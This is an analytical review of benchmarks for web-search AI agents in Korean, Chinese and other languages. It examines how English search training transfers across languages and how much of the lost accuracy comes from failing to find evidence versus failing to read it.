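Paired scores are more useful for comparing agents, because the difference in difficulty between the two tests affects all agents tested under the same conditions. If one agent scores 15 points lower in Chinese than in English and another scores 5 points higher, the first is probably weaker in Chinese, relative to its English, than the second. This comparison requires both scores from the same set-up, and many developers publish only the English one. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, gives no BrowseComp-ZH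 score for its larger model, V4-Pro.

### K-BrowseComp

*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test for Korean. Seventeen contributors wrote questions without help from language models. Each question has at least four steps or four separate conditions, and all the evidence has to be public web text, with no logins, PDFs or images. The research team checked the questions manually and kept 300. In 160, each finding leads to the next search, and in the other 140, the answer is the one thing that meets several independent conditions.

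One question starts from item 29 in the Korean language paper of a June 2018 mock university entrance exam. The agent has to find the poem covered in that item, identify the poet as Lee Su-ik, find his tenth published collection, and name its thirteenth poem. The contributor's route to the answer ends with the book's table of contents. This information isn't hidden, but no one has had much reason to write it down in English.

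Each model had one attempt at each question and could make up to ten searches, all through Perplexity Search. GPT-5.4-mini extracted and marked the answers. The last two columns give the average number of searches when the model was right and when it was wrong.

| Model | Developer | Accuracy (%) | Searches, right | Searches, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 45.67 | 7.09 | 9.21 |
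| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 30.67 | 7.88 | 9.51 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 30.67 | 8.23 | 9.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 30.00 | 7.47 | 9.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 23.33 | 5.20 | 8.10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 12.00 | 8.11 | 9.69 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Google | 11.33 | 5.26 | 6.73 |
| K-EXAONE-236B-A23B | LG | 10.33 | 8.35 | 9.45 |
| A.X-4.0 | SK Telecom | 5.33 | 2.38 | 1.43 |
| HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B | Naver | 2.33 | 6.71 | 6.84 |
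| Kanana-2-30B-A3B-Thinking | Kakao | 0.00 | – | – |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right less often than GPT-5.5, but its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, called calibration error, was 17.7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 31.9 for GPT-5.5.

Scores also varied by subject. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 51.4% of the entertainment questions but only 25.0% of those on science, IT and academia, where no other model scored above 10%. The science, IT and academia group has only 20 questions, so its exact percentages mean little. Still, Lee and colleagues note that many of its questions require linking researcher profiles, affiliations and institutional announcements across several sites, whereas the public web covers Korean entertainers and their records fairly well.

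### Is the drop due to Korean?

On the English BrowseComp, GPT-5.5 scores 84.4%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 83.4% and GLM-5.1 79.3%. Their Korean scores are 39, 53 and 49 points lower, respectively. Sampling error on 300 questions is about 6 points either way, too small to explain these drops. Lee and colleagues call the drop substantial, but it doesn't necessarily measure the effect of working in Korean.

But the language wasn't the only thing that changed. DeepSeek's English runs allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens, with a Python tool and context management. The Korean runs allowed ten searches. The search tool was different too, and so were the questions. For GPT-5.5, the drop splits into two parts:

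$$84.4 - 45.7 = \underbrace{(84.4 - x)}_{\text{budget and tools}} + \underbrace{(x - 45.7)}_{\text{language and questions}}$$

Here $x$ is the score that GPT-5.5 would get on the English BrowseComp with ten searches through Perplexity. Lee and colleagues ran no English control, so $x$ is unknown. The search budget and tools would explain little of the drop if $x$ is 80 and most of it if $x$ is 50.

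The ten-search limit could be the main reason DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower in Korean than in English. When it was wrong, it had used 9.80 searches on average, so at least four in five of those runs must have reached the limit. That is at least 168 questions, or 56% of the test. If more searches had led to the right answer on all 168, the Korean score would have been 86%, slightly above the English one. This is certainly too optimistic, since hard questions use up searches and many of those runs would have failed anyway. The limit's effect on GPT-5.5 is less clear, because its average of 9.21 implies only that at least a fifth or so of its wrong runs reached the limit.

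Lee and colleagues did vary the budget and the search service, but only for two weaker models, on 100 questions of which 20 came from a separate synthetic set:

| Model | Perplexity, 10 searches | Perplexity, 20 searches | Exa, 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 28% | 17% |
| K-EXAONE-236B-A23B | 12% | 16% | 15% |

Doubling the search budget did not improve Gemma's score, but Gemma averaged only 8.10 searches on the main-test questions it got wrong, so it often stopped before the limit and had less use for a higher one. K-EXAONE was closer to the limit and gained 4 points, though on 100 questions that could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the obvious model to test with twenty or two hundred searches.

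From this experiment, Lee and colleagues conclude that neither the number of searches nor the choice of service predicts success very well. That conclusion does not fit well with Gemma's results, since its correct answers fell from 29 to 17 when it switched to Exa, another search service. The search tool can also make a large difference in English. On BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 55.9% to 70.1% by replacing BM25 with a dense retriever. A poor match between Perplexity's index and the Korean web could therefore lower scores by many points even if the agent is no worse at Korean.

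The questions may also be harder. Lee and colleagues encouraged contributors to try their drafts on models with web access to check that they were difficult, while *BrowseComp* could only check its questions against the models of early 2025. A test tuned against newer models will probably be harder for those models, whatever its language. Prior knowledge may widen the difference, because a model that already partly knows the answer only has to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether search agents are searching or just verifying what they already know. If models remember more about American television than about Korean mock exams, some of the drop in scores comes from that difference in memory.

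Lee and colleagues also gave 30 of the verified questions to native Korean speakers, who had half an hour for each and could use search engines but not language models. They solved one, while GPT-5.5 had solved 15 of the same 30. Only four people took part, and BrowseComp's human testers had two hours per question, so the result doesn't show whether this test is harder than BrowseComp. But for these four, being fluent in Korean wasn't enough to solve most of the questions in the time they had.

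An English control would be cheap, since Lee and colleagues spent about 500 US dollars on model calls for the entire project. Running GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 300 BrowseComp questions with the same limit of ten searches would give $x$ for both. Running both models on the Korean questions with a few hundred searches would show how much of the drop a larger search budget removes. These tests would not fully separate the effect of language from the difficulty of the questions, but they would leave far fewer plausible explanations.

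### How the agents failed

Lee and colleagues read failed runs and listed nine kinds of failure. They published no counts for the 300 verified questions. The counts below are for 100 extra questions that a language model wrote, and some of these have more than one label.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete run | The agent gives no valid final answer | not included |
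| Poor first direction | The opening searches lead nowhere useful | 1 |
| Evidence out of reach | The structure of a site hides the page or fact | 14 |
| Broken link between sources | The agent fails to connect facts from different sites | 13 |
| Misread table or list | The agent takes the wrong value from a structured page | 59 |
| Wrong result chosen | The right evidence comes up, but the agent picks something else | 6 |
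| Unresolved name | The agent misses an alias, spelling variant or historical name | 8 |
| Lost condition | The answer meets some of the conditions but not all | 21 |
| Faulty reasoning | The agent makes a mistake in counting, ordering or dates | 13 |

The counts mostly show which failures Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably trigger with its questions, so the 59 labelled as table-reading failures don't show that agents on the Korean web mostly fail at reading tables. Claude started from a Korean page, wrote a question aimed at one of the failures, and kept it only if GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both got it wrong. It then labelled the failure itself. It also had to discard any question whose answer came up directly in search results, which favours small details buried in a page. One question, for example, asks for the file size of a PDF in a polar research institute's repository.

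The synthetic questions were harder than the verified ones for GPT-5.5, which scored 26% on them and 45.67% on the verified set. They were easier for the native speakers, who solved 8 out of 30 instead of 1. Lee and colleagues therefore report the two sets separately.

Errors on the verified questions are described only in general terms. Once an agent has found relevant evidence, the most common problems are that it doesn't finish the run, fails to connect sources, chooses the wrong result or loses track of a condition in the question. In one run, the agent had to identify a K-pop group from clues about a competition before its debut, a member's nationality and its album releases. It searched for the clues separately, matched them to different groups, and answered with the group Winner, which didn't fit the clue about albums. The correct answer was Ladies' Code.

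An agent could easily make the same mistake with American bands, so it isn't specific to Korean. That is some evidence that much of the difficulty comes from keeping track of a long search. But the statement only covers runs in which the agent had already found relevant evidence. It leaves out the runs that failed because the agent never found any, where poor Korean queries would do the most damage. Reading in a weaker language might well make an agent lose track more often, but checking this would require comparing error rates in the two languages, and there are no matching counts for English.

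A tester can reuse the list, ideally by having a native speaker of each language label a random sample of failures. Poor first directions, evidence out of reach and unresolved names are probably the failures most likely to increase outside English, because avoiding them depends on knowing local phrasing, sites and spelling.

### Korean-developed models

Models from Korean companies score poorly, which suggests that knowledge of Korean is not the main thing missing. The best of them, LG's K-EXAONE, scored 10.33%, about level with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model than K-EXAONE, scored more than twice as high.

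The four models failed for different reasons. Kakao's Kanana often produced malformed tool calls and never completed a valid run, so its score of zero does not measure its knowledge of Korean. Naver's HyperCLOVA X usually began sensibly but rarely settled on a final answer. SK Telecom's A.X-4.0 averaged only 1.43 searches on the questions it got wrong. In one run, it put nearly all the clues about a historical figure into a single query, got several plausible names back, and gave up without checking them properly.

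One question required K-EXAONE to identify a character from a set of free KakaoTalk emoticons, then the artist, then the artist's YouTube channel. Its first query found the right promotion and a list of the characters. It then searched for the artist before identifying the character, and its later queries misspelled character names. A model from a Korean company can apparently still write bad Korean queries, so a developer's nationality is only a rough guide to how well its model handles the language.

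BrowseComp-ZH had shown a similar pattern a year earlier, when OpenAI's Deep Research beat every Chinese search product that Zhou and colleagues tried. In both tests, familiarity with the local language couldn't make up for weak search skills. This is fairly good evidence that search skill is necessary, but much weaker evidence that search skill learned in English is enough. The models that did well also had multilingual training whose extent outsiders can't measure, and their developers may have trained them to search in several languages.

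SK Telecom made A.X-4.0 by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on Korean text, so comparing the two models would test part of this. Running the original Qwen model on the same 300 questions, with the same ten searches, would show whether the extra Korean training helped with search, made no difference, or made the model less likely to search at all.

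## How much of the gain from English training data appears on the Chinese web

Open search agents could show how much of the benefit of English search training carries over to the Chinese web, because their developers name the starting model and usually test on both BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. But most developers publish scores only for the trained agent, not for the starting model.

Li and colleagues collected such final scores to compare other agents with their own, WebSailor-V2. All the open agents in the comparison score higher on the Chinese test, BrowseComp-ZH, than on the English one, BrowseComp, but by very different amounts. ASearcher-Web-32B scores 5.2% in English and 15.6% in Chinese. MiroThinker-32B and DeepDiver-V2-38B score 13.0% and 13.4% in English, but 17.0% and 34.6% in Chinese. Better search training could explain the difference between these two, but so could a starting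 model that already knew more about China.

### What the agents trained on

In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) made questions by following random paths through two knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and the links between them. A language model then made the details vaguer, for example by turning a date into a range. One graph, KILT, draws on the English Wikipedia, and the other, AMiner, covers academic publications, so the questions are almost certainly in English.

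In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained ASearcher almost entirely in English. They used two English question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and had a model build harder questions from simple ones. They also used a small part of WebWalkerQA, which has questions in both Chinese and English. WebExplorer's questions, built from Wikipedia entries, are probably in English too.

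The language of the training data for Alibaba's two agents, WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch, is unknown. The sample questions in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) are in English, but there are too few to establish the overall mix. The Tongyi team describes its results as strong generalisation across English and Chinese tasks, but if the training included many Chinese questions, the Chinese score isn't evidence of transfer from English.

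### Scores before and after training

Of these teams, only Lu, Hou and colleagues report how their models scored on both tests before training, using the same browsing tools. They trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and GLM-Z1-9B, a smaller model from Z.ai. They first trained each model to imitate 858 successful search runs by Claude 4 Sonnet, then used reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions.

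The earliest published scores for WebExplorer and WebSailor-V2 were measured after the imitation stage, so their rows show only the gain from reinforcement learning. The last column shows the carried-over gain, which is the Chinese gain divided by the English gain.

| Agent | Starting model | Stages covered | BrowseComp (%) | BrowseComp-ZH (%) | Carried-over gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 1.3 → 15.3 | 14.5 → 29.7 | 1.09 |
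| DeepDive-9B | GLM-Z1-9B | Both | 0.6 → 6.3 | 1.7 → 15.1 | 2.35 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 7.9 → 15.7 | 21.3 → 32.0 | 1.37 |
| WebSailor-V2 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning | 24.4 → 35.3 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 1.45 |

In every row, the Chinese score rose by at least as many points as the English one. DeepDive-32B gained 15.2 points in Chinese and 14.0 in English, a ratio of about 1.1. A cautious margin of error, which treats the runs before and after training as unrelated samples, puts that ratio between about 0.6 and 1.6, so it is fairly safe to say that a large part of the gain carried over to Chinese.

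The two tests differ in difficulty, so the ratios above 1 don't show that training helps Chinese more than English. GLM-Z1-9B started near zero on both, so its ratio of 2.35 is mostly the ratio of its two final scores and probably reflects easier Chinese questions. The ratios for WebExplorer and WebSailor-V2 are within sampling error of 1. If transfer were measured by relative gains, DeepDive-32B's would look weak, because its English score rose nearly twelvefold while its Chinese score doubled.

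Another problem with the starting scores is that the untrained QwQ-32B hardly searched. It averaged 1.2 tool calls per Chinese question and scored 14.5% with browsing, barely above its 13.5% without. Search-o1, which prompts QwQ-32B to search but doesn't train it further, is a fairer starting point. Lu, Hou and colleagues list its scores as 2.8% in English and 17.9% in Chinese, which puts DeepDive-32B's carried-over gain at 0.94. Li and colleagues give DeepDive-32B lower final scores, 14.8% in English and 25.6% in Chinese, possibly from an earlier version. Measured from the untrained QwQ-32B, those scores put the carried-over gain at 0.82. All three figures suggest that most of the gain carried over.

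ASearcher's BrowseComp scores are much less informative. Gao and colleagues don't report either BrowseComp test, so the 5.2% and 15.6% come from other teams. The GAIA score beside them matches an earlier version of ASearcher, not the final one. ASearcher scored 3.9 points higher than the untrained QwQ-32B in English and 1.1 higher in Chinese, a ratio of 0.28. Compared with Search-o1, it scored 2.4 points higher in English but 2.3 lower in Chinese. These differences are too small to give a reliable ratio when the scores come from different set-ups.

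Gao and colleagues ran their own comparison of the agent before and after reinforcement learning, using other tests. Its score rose by 15.0 points on GAIA, which is in English, and by 22.4 points on xBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese search test with 100 questions. These gains also suggest that the training helped in Chinese, although the two tests are even less alike than the BrowseComp pair.

Tongyi DeepResearch scores 43.4% in English and 46.7% in Chinese, but there are no scores from before its training on either test. It beats WebSailor-V2, which the same laboratory trained from a closely related starting model, by 8.1 points in English and 2.6 in Chinese. This is at most a hint that further training can favour English, because the two agents' training differed in several ways and the Chinese difference is within sampling error.

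Newer agents still improve in Chinese. *SearchArt* reports that post-training raised its 27-billion-parameter agent's BrowseComp-ZH score by 12.29 points, or 19.79%, which implies a rise from about 62% to 74%. This was the agent's largest improvement. Its second-largest relative gain was 17.56%, on a report-writing test, so its relative gain on the English BrowseComp must have been smaller than that.

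*LexiHorizon* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B before and after reinforcement learning, using the same search engine, tools, budget and marking. A transfer study needs those controls, but the tests include only the Chinese BrowseComp. *ABSeeker* (2026) covers both languages and compares its agent with others of about 4 and 30 billion parameters. But comparisons between finished agents have the same weakness as Li and colleagues' comparison.

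### The head start in Chinese

The main rival explanation for these gains is that the models were already good at Chinese. Most of the agents start from Qwen models, which were pretrained on a lot of Chinese text. They can already read Chinese pages and write sensible Chinese queries, so training only has to teach them to search. If so, we can infer little from these results about Korean, and even less about Yoruba, which has far less text on the web.

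Without browsing, QwQ-32B correctly answered 13.5% of the Chinese questions and 1.7% of the English ones, which suggests how large the head start is.

GLM-Z1-9B provides some evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. It isn't a Qwen model, and it answered only 2.4% of the Chinese questions from memory, yet training raised its score by 13.4 points. The gain therefore doesn't depend on using Qwen or on already knowing many of the answers. But it also comes from a Chinese company and could already read Chinese well when the search training began. A stronger test would start from a model with little Chinese pretraining, which none of these agents did.

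Chinese isn't always the easiest language for Qwen models. In the simulated phone tasks of Caciolai and colleagues, a small Qwen model lost more performance in Chinese than in Spanish. It lost far more in Hindi than in either, so a carried-over gain near 1 in Chinese is not a reason to expect one in Hindi.

### Which parts of the skill carry over

The habit of searching persistently seems to carry over easily from English to Chinese. When Lu, Hou and colleagues trained QwQ-32B to imitate search runs on English questions from HotpotQA, its average number of tool calls on BrowseComp-ZH rose from 1.2 to 11.1, but its accuracy fell from 14.5% to 13.5%.

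Harder training questions worked better. After learning to imitate runs on the knowledge-graph questions, the model made 24.1 calls per Chinese question and scored 19.0%. The main results give 23.0% for what appears to be the same stage, so differences of a few points may not mean much. HotpotQA training did raise the xBench-DeepSearch score, from 27.0% to 35.0%. HotpotQA questions usually name clearly what to search for, whereas BrowseComp questions hide it, so the difficulty of the training questions may matter as much as their language.

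The benefit also depends on how many tool calls the agent can make. On BrowseComp-ZH, the trained DeepDive-32B outperformed the untrained model only when it was allowed more than 16 tool calls. A test with a lower limit would have shown no benefit in Chinese from the training. K-BrowseComp allows only ten searches, so it could miss a gain in Korean for the same reason.

Splitting up a question and checking the answer should also carry over to Chinese, since neither depends much on vocabulary. Gao and colleagues illustrate both with a GAIA question about the animals used in scientific studies. The agent has to identify a bacterial species from a clue about Copenhagen, then find the right papers and compare them. Search-R1-32B put too many unknowns into each query and invented conclusions. Search-o1 found the papers but missed key details and didn't correct its mistakes. ASearcher broke the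 question into precise searches, listed the candidate animals, settled on mice and then checked its earlier conclusions. This single English example shows what ASearcher learned, but not whether it does the same in Chinese.

An agent trained on questions built from the English Wikipedia won't learn from them when to try Baidu Baike, how a foreign name is usually written in Chinese, or how Chinese companies word announcements. Qwen models may have learned much of this in pretraining. For a language with little pretraining text, a model is unlikely to learn the equivalent from either pretraining or training on English questions.

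An agent that can read a language still may not search in it, and Zeng and colleagues add that agents may lose track of which languages they have already tried. The language of the documents also matters. In tests by Lu, Zeng and colleagues with one of the stronger retrievers, accuracy fell by roughly 16 to 23 points when the documents were translations.

Rewards could influence these habits, as DeepDive's reward shows. It includes a penalty for repetitive searching:

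$$r' = r - 0.1\,S$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct, well-formed run and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the average keyword overlap between pairs of queries. A Chinese translation of an English query shares almost no keywords with it, so the formula treats it as a new search. This gives the agent a small incentive to switch languages, although Lu, Hou and colleagues designed the penalty only to reduce repetition. With English training questions, switching would rarely lead to the right answer, and a right answer counts for much more than low keyword overlap.

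### Adding Chinese questions

One experiment added Chinese search data. Lu, Hou and colleagues replaced the knowledge-graph questions with 2,997 English and 275 Chinese questions, which annotators wrote with OpenAI's o3 and modelled on BrowseComp. DeepDive-32B's score rose from 29.7% to 33.9% on BrowseComp-ZH and from 50.0% to 56.0% on xBench-DeepSearch. The researchers credit these gains to the Chinese questions.

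There is only weak evidence that the 275 Chinese training questions raised the Chinese score. There was no run without them, and a 4.2-point rise on 289 test questions is within sampling error. The English BrowseComp score rose by more, from 15.3% to 22.2%, and the new English training questions were also more like the test than the old ones, so better questions in general could explain all the gains.

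None of the studies here changes only the language of the training data. To do that, a developer could train the same starting model several times, with the same number of questions each time:

- English questions only
- the same questions translated into Korean
- questions of similar difficulty written from the Korean web
- an equal mix of English and natively written Korean questions

The example runs should be in the same language as the questions, and everything else should be the same across versions. Each version needs several training runs because reinforcement learning results vary between runs. The developer would then test all of them on paired questions in English, Korean and a language absent from all the training sets.

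If the English-trained agent matched the others in Korean, Korean search data would be unnecessary. If translated questions helped as much as natively written ones, the benefit would probably come from practice working in Korean. If only the natively written questions helped, knowledge of the Korean web would be the more likely cause. Testing Swahili too would be useful, because in the reasoning puzzles of *GRPO Beyond English*, training in the target language made more difference for Swahili than for French.

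The experiment needn't use reinforcement learning at first. In DeepDive's main results, imitation alone provided 8.5 of the 15.2 points gained in Chinese, using only 858 example runs. ASearcher's reinforcement learning, by comparison, took about 16,000 GPU hours. But a developer who writes a small native set may get poor results from training on it directly. Li and colleagues trained directly on BrowseComp's questions and got much worse results than with their synthetic ones. They suspect that human-written questions are too few and too varied to learn from.

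A tester could get a first estimate for Korean without any training by running QwQ-32B and DeepDive-32B, which are both public, on the 300 K-BrowseComp questions with a limit of about 100 tool calls. If DeepDive-32B gained only two or three points over QwQ-32B, the large gain in Chinese would look much more like a result of Chinese pretraining, unless the Korean questions were too hard for both models.

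## Separating failure to find evidence from failure to read it

When an agent gets a question wrong in another language, it may never have found the right pages, or it may have found them and failed to use them. Better queries or a different retriever can fix the first problem, but the second probably needs a different model. Researchers can't tell the two apart by testing on the live web, because nobody knows all the pages that would have supported the answer.

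XBCP (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) uses a fixed corpus with human-labelled evidence. The corpus comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions and documents are in English.

### BrowseComp-Plus

Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question together with its answer, and asked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, marking the relevant passages and looking for missing evidence. After this check, 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. Each remaining question has about six evidence documents on average, and about three of those contain the answer.

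The corpus also needed pages that look relevant but aren't, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them. With these distractors, the corpus has 100,195 documents.

When a question's evidence documents are known, we can measure evidence recall, the share of those documents that the agent's searches returned at any point in the run. We can also measure accuracy in the oracle condition, where the agent gets all the evidence documents without searching. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly in the oracle condition but only 14.58% when it searched with BM25. The evidence is therefore sufficient for nearly all the questions, and most of the difficulty is in finding it.

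Evidence recall can understate how much evidence an agent found, because unlabelled documents may contain the same facts. In the BrowseComp-Plus results that Tevatron, a retrieval software project, keeps on Hugging Face, one GPT-5 agent has 78.4% accuracy but only 48.9% recall.

### What XBCP changes

Lu and colleagues kept the questions and answers in English and had GPT-5.4 translate the evidence documents into Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They made two versions of the corpus. In the cross-lingual setting, all the evidence for a question is in one language. Each of the 12 languages has 69 or 70 questions, including English, which has 70. In the multilingual setting, they randomly assigned one of the 12 languages to each of the 5,040 evidence documents, so one question may depend on pages in Portuguese, Zulu and Japanese.

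Bilingual experts compared 200 translations in each language with the originals and rated them from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning a few minor errors. Average accuracy ranged from 4.10 in Zulu to 4.89 in Portuguese. This is reassuring, but the documents in the corpus average over 5,000 words, so a translation could rate well overall and still get wrong the one name or date a question depends on.

The main experiments use four agents: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B (both open models from OpenAI), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An appendix adds Tongyi DeepResearch. The retrievers are BM25 and four multilingual dense models. The table compares results on the original English corpus with results in the cross-lingual setting, both using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest retriever overall.

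| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Share of accuracy lost | Evidence recall (%) | Searches per question | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 → 42.3 | 35% | 72.8 → 53.8 | 28.5 → 34.9 | 11.9 → 19.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 39.6 → 25.1 | 37% | 58.1 → 45.0 | 27.7 → 34.5 | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6 → 18.0 | 53% | 43.1 → 26.7 | 13.9 → 16.3 | 36.2 → 45.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 → 15.2 | 60% | 48.2 → 28.9 | 25.4 → 30.5 | 42.5 → 57.5 |
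| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 → 11.9 | 64% | 42.9 → 24.0 | 13.2 → 14.2 | 34.6 → 42.6 |

These averages slightly understate the damage, since they include the 70 questions with English evidence. Without those, GPT-OSS-120B answered 98 of 760 questions, or 12.9%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Tongyi DeepResearch both lost a little over a third of their English accuracy, and the difference between those proportions is well within sampling error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more percentage points (22.4, against 14.6 for Tongyi) because its English accuracy was higher to begin with. The other three agents lost more than half of their English accuracy, and the difference between them and the first two is too large to be chance.

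Tongyi is the most interesting case for transfer because it has about the same English accuracy as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6 but keeps much more of it. Its search training may be the reason. The number of searches alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-120B searched nearly as often. But the effect of search training can't be confirmed, because XBCP doesn't include the Qwen model that Tongyi was trained from, and the language mix of Tongyi's training data is unknown.

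All five agents searched more when the evidence was in another language, but the extra searches didn't make up for the lost accuracy. Their confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether their answers were correct. If GPT-OSS-120B was overconfident throughout, its calibration errors imply that its average confidence fell by only about 8 points while its accuracy fell by 23. DeepSeek's confidence fell by about 15 points for a similar drop in accuracy, so it reflected more of the decline.

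Citations also got worse. GPT-OSS-120B cited sources for 61% of the English-evidence questions and 43% of the cross-lingual ones. Among answers with citations, the share that cited none of the right documents rose from about 45% to 70%. For two thirds of the cross-lingual answers that did this, the searches never returned a right document, and the agent cited English distractors on a similar topic. A user who trusts an answer because it cites sources would often be misled.

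Most agents scored about the same in the multilingual setting as in the cross-lingual setting, but DeepSeek scored 48.8% in the multilingual setting, 6.5 points higher. When a question's six documents are in random languages, about two questions in five still have at least one document in English. A strong agent may be able to start from that document and use it to find the others.

### How much of the loss comes from reading

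For GPT-OSS-120B, the published scores are:

| Evidence | Agent must search | Agent receives all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 38.07% | 94.70% |
| Cross-lingual | 15.18% | 85.28% |
| Cross-lingual, with prompt and question also translated | – | 79.90% |

The gap between searching and receiving the evidence is 70.10 points in the cross-lingual setting, which could suggest that language makes search fail on a huge scale. But the gap is already 56.63 points in English. Language adds the difference between them, so the whole loss splits into

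$$\underbrace{38.07-15.18}_{22.89} = \underbrace{(94.70-85.28)}_{9.42,\ \text{reading}} + \underbrace{(70.10-56.63)}_{13.47,\ \text{finding}}$$

By this calculation, reading failures account for 41% of the loss, which is probably too high. The 9.42 points come from a test that gave the agent the evidence for every question, whereas a searching agent can misread only the evidence it finds.

An alternative is to treat accuracy as the chance of finding enough evidence multiplied by the chance of answering correctly from it:

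$$0.381 = 0.402 \times 0.947 \qquad\qquad 0.152 = 0.178 \times 0.853$$

The left side is for English evidence and the right side is for the cross-lingual setting. If the agent read translated evidence as well as it reads English evidence, but searched no better than it does now, its score would rise from 15% to only about 17%. If it searched as well as it does in English, but read translations no better than it does now, its score would rise to 34%. By this calculation, failure to find evidence is a far bigger problem than failure to read it, which explains only about a tenth of the loss on a logarithmic scale.

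This estimate probably understates reading failures. An agent that misreads a page in its third search will choose a worse fourth query, and the calculation counts the evidence it then misses as a failure to find.

A third comparison uses runs in which the agent found about the same share of the evidence in English as in translation. BM25 is a weak retriever even in English, so its recall there is close to Qwen3-Embedding-8B's in the cross-lingual setting.

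| Agent | English evidence, BM25: recall / accuracy (%) | Cross-lingual, Qwen3-Embedding-8B: recall / accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.6 / 15.2 | 24.0 / 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.2 / 22.7 | 28.9 / 15.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24.1 / 21.7 | 26.7 / 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.1 / 45.1 | 53.8 / 42.3 |

Every agent scored lower in the cross-lingual setting. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference is about 6 or 7 points after allowing for its slightly lower recall, somewhat over a quarter of the total loss. The comparison is rough, because the two retrievers don't find the same documents or help with the same questions. Still, by all three methods, most of the loss comes from failing to find evidence, and a smaller but real part comes from failing to use it.

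Higher reasoning effort doesn't solve either problem. At high effort in the cross-lingual setting, GPT-OSS-20B made about 29 searches per question, found 33% of the evidence, and scored 15.18%. At low effort with English evidence, it got the same score with two searches and 18% of the evidence. It therefore needed nearly twice as much of the evidence to do equally well in the cross-lingual setting.

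### Translating the prompt as well

In the oracle condition, Lu and colleagues translated the instructions and the question into the language of the evidence. Accuracy fell from 85.28% to 79.90% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 77.59% to 71.67% for GPT-OSS-20B, even though the agents no longer had to switch languages.

Lu and colleagues conclude that these models follow instructions more reliably in English. That is plausible, but badly translated questions could produce the same result. Experts rated the documents but not the questions, and Kim and colleagues found in GAIA how much damage badly translated questions can do. The drop is only 5 or 6 points, so similar defects could explain much of it.

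Either way, developers who can choose should keep the standing instructions in English unless a test shows that another language works better. Users will still write questions in their own languages, and this experiment changed the language of the instructions and the question together, so it can't show which caused the harm.

### Results by language

The table gives accuracy in the cross-lingual setting, again with Qwen3-Embedding-8B for the runs that involve searching.

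| Evidence language | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searching | GPT-OSS-120B, searching | GPT-OSS-120B, evidence supplied | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71% | 40% | 93% | 93% |
| German | 58% | 26% | 93% | 94% |
| Portuguese | 57% | 20% | 97% | 96% |
| French | 51% | 19% | 91% | 97% |
| Spanish | 42% | 22% | 93% | 90% |
| Chinese | 51% | 6% | 77% | 91% |
| Korean | 42% | 9% | 77% | 86% |
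| Japanese | 20% | 3% | 75% | 74% |
| Swahili | 35% | 17% | 84% | 90% |
| Wolof | 32% | 6% | 80% | 87% |
| Yoruba | 25% | 7% | 87% | 94% |
| Zulu | 23% | 7% | 77% | 78% |

Each percentage is based on about 69 questions, so the margin of error is about ±12 points for a score near 50% and ±9 points for a score near 20%. GPT-OSS-120B's 3% in Japanese is two correct answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 10%. The questions also differ between languages, so DeepSeek's 15-point gap between Spanish and Portuguese could easily mean that the Spanish set has harder questions.

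The Japanese result is too low for that explanation. DeepSeek solved 64.7% of all 830 questions with English evidence. If questions were assigned to languages at random, it should have solved around 50% of even an unlucky draw of 69 with English evidence, but it solved 20% in Japanese. The other agents also did badly in Japanese, but they had the same 69 questions, so their scores aren't independent confirmation.

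It would be better to compare results on each language's questions with results on the same questions when the evidence is in English. The original-corpus runs already include the questions with English evidence, so this would need only results for individual questions, not new runs.

Lu and colleagues report that Qwen3.6, when searching, scored 18.4% on high-resource languages and 10.9% on low-resource ones. Among the high-resource languages, it answered 25% of the questions with evidence in the four European languages other than English, but only 10% of those with evidence in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The East Asian languages were therefore no easier for it than the African ones, although they have far more text on the web. DeepSeek scored 52% on the European languages, 38% on the East Asian ones and 29% on the African ones.

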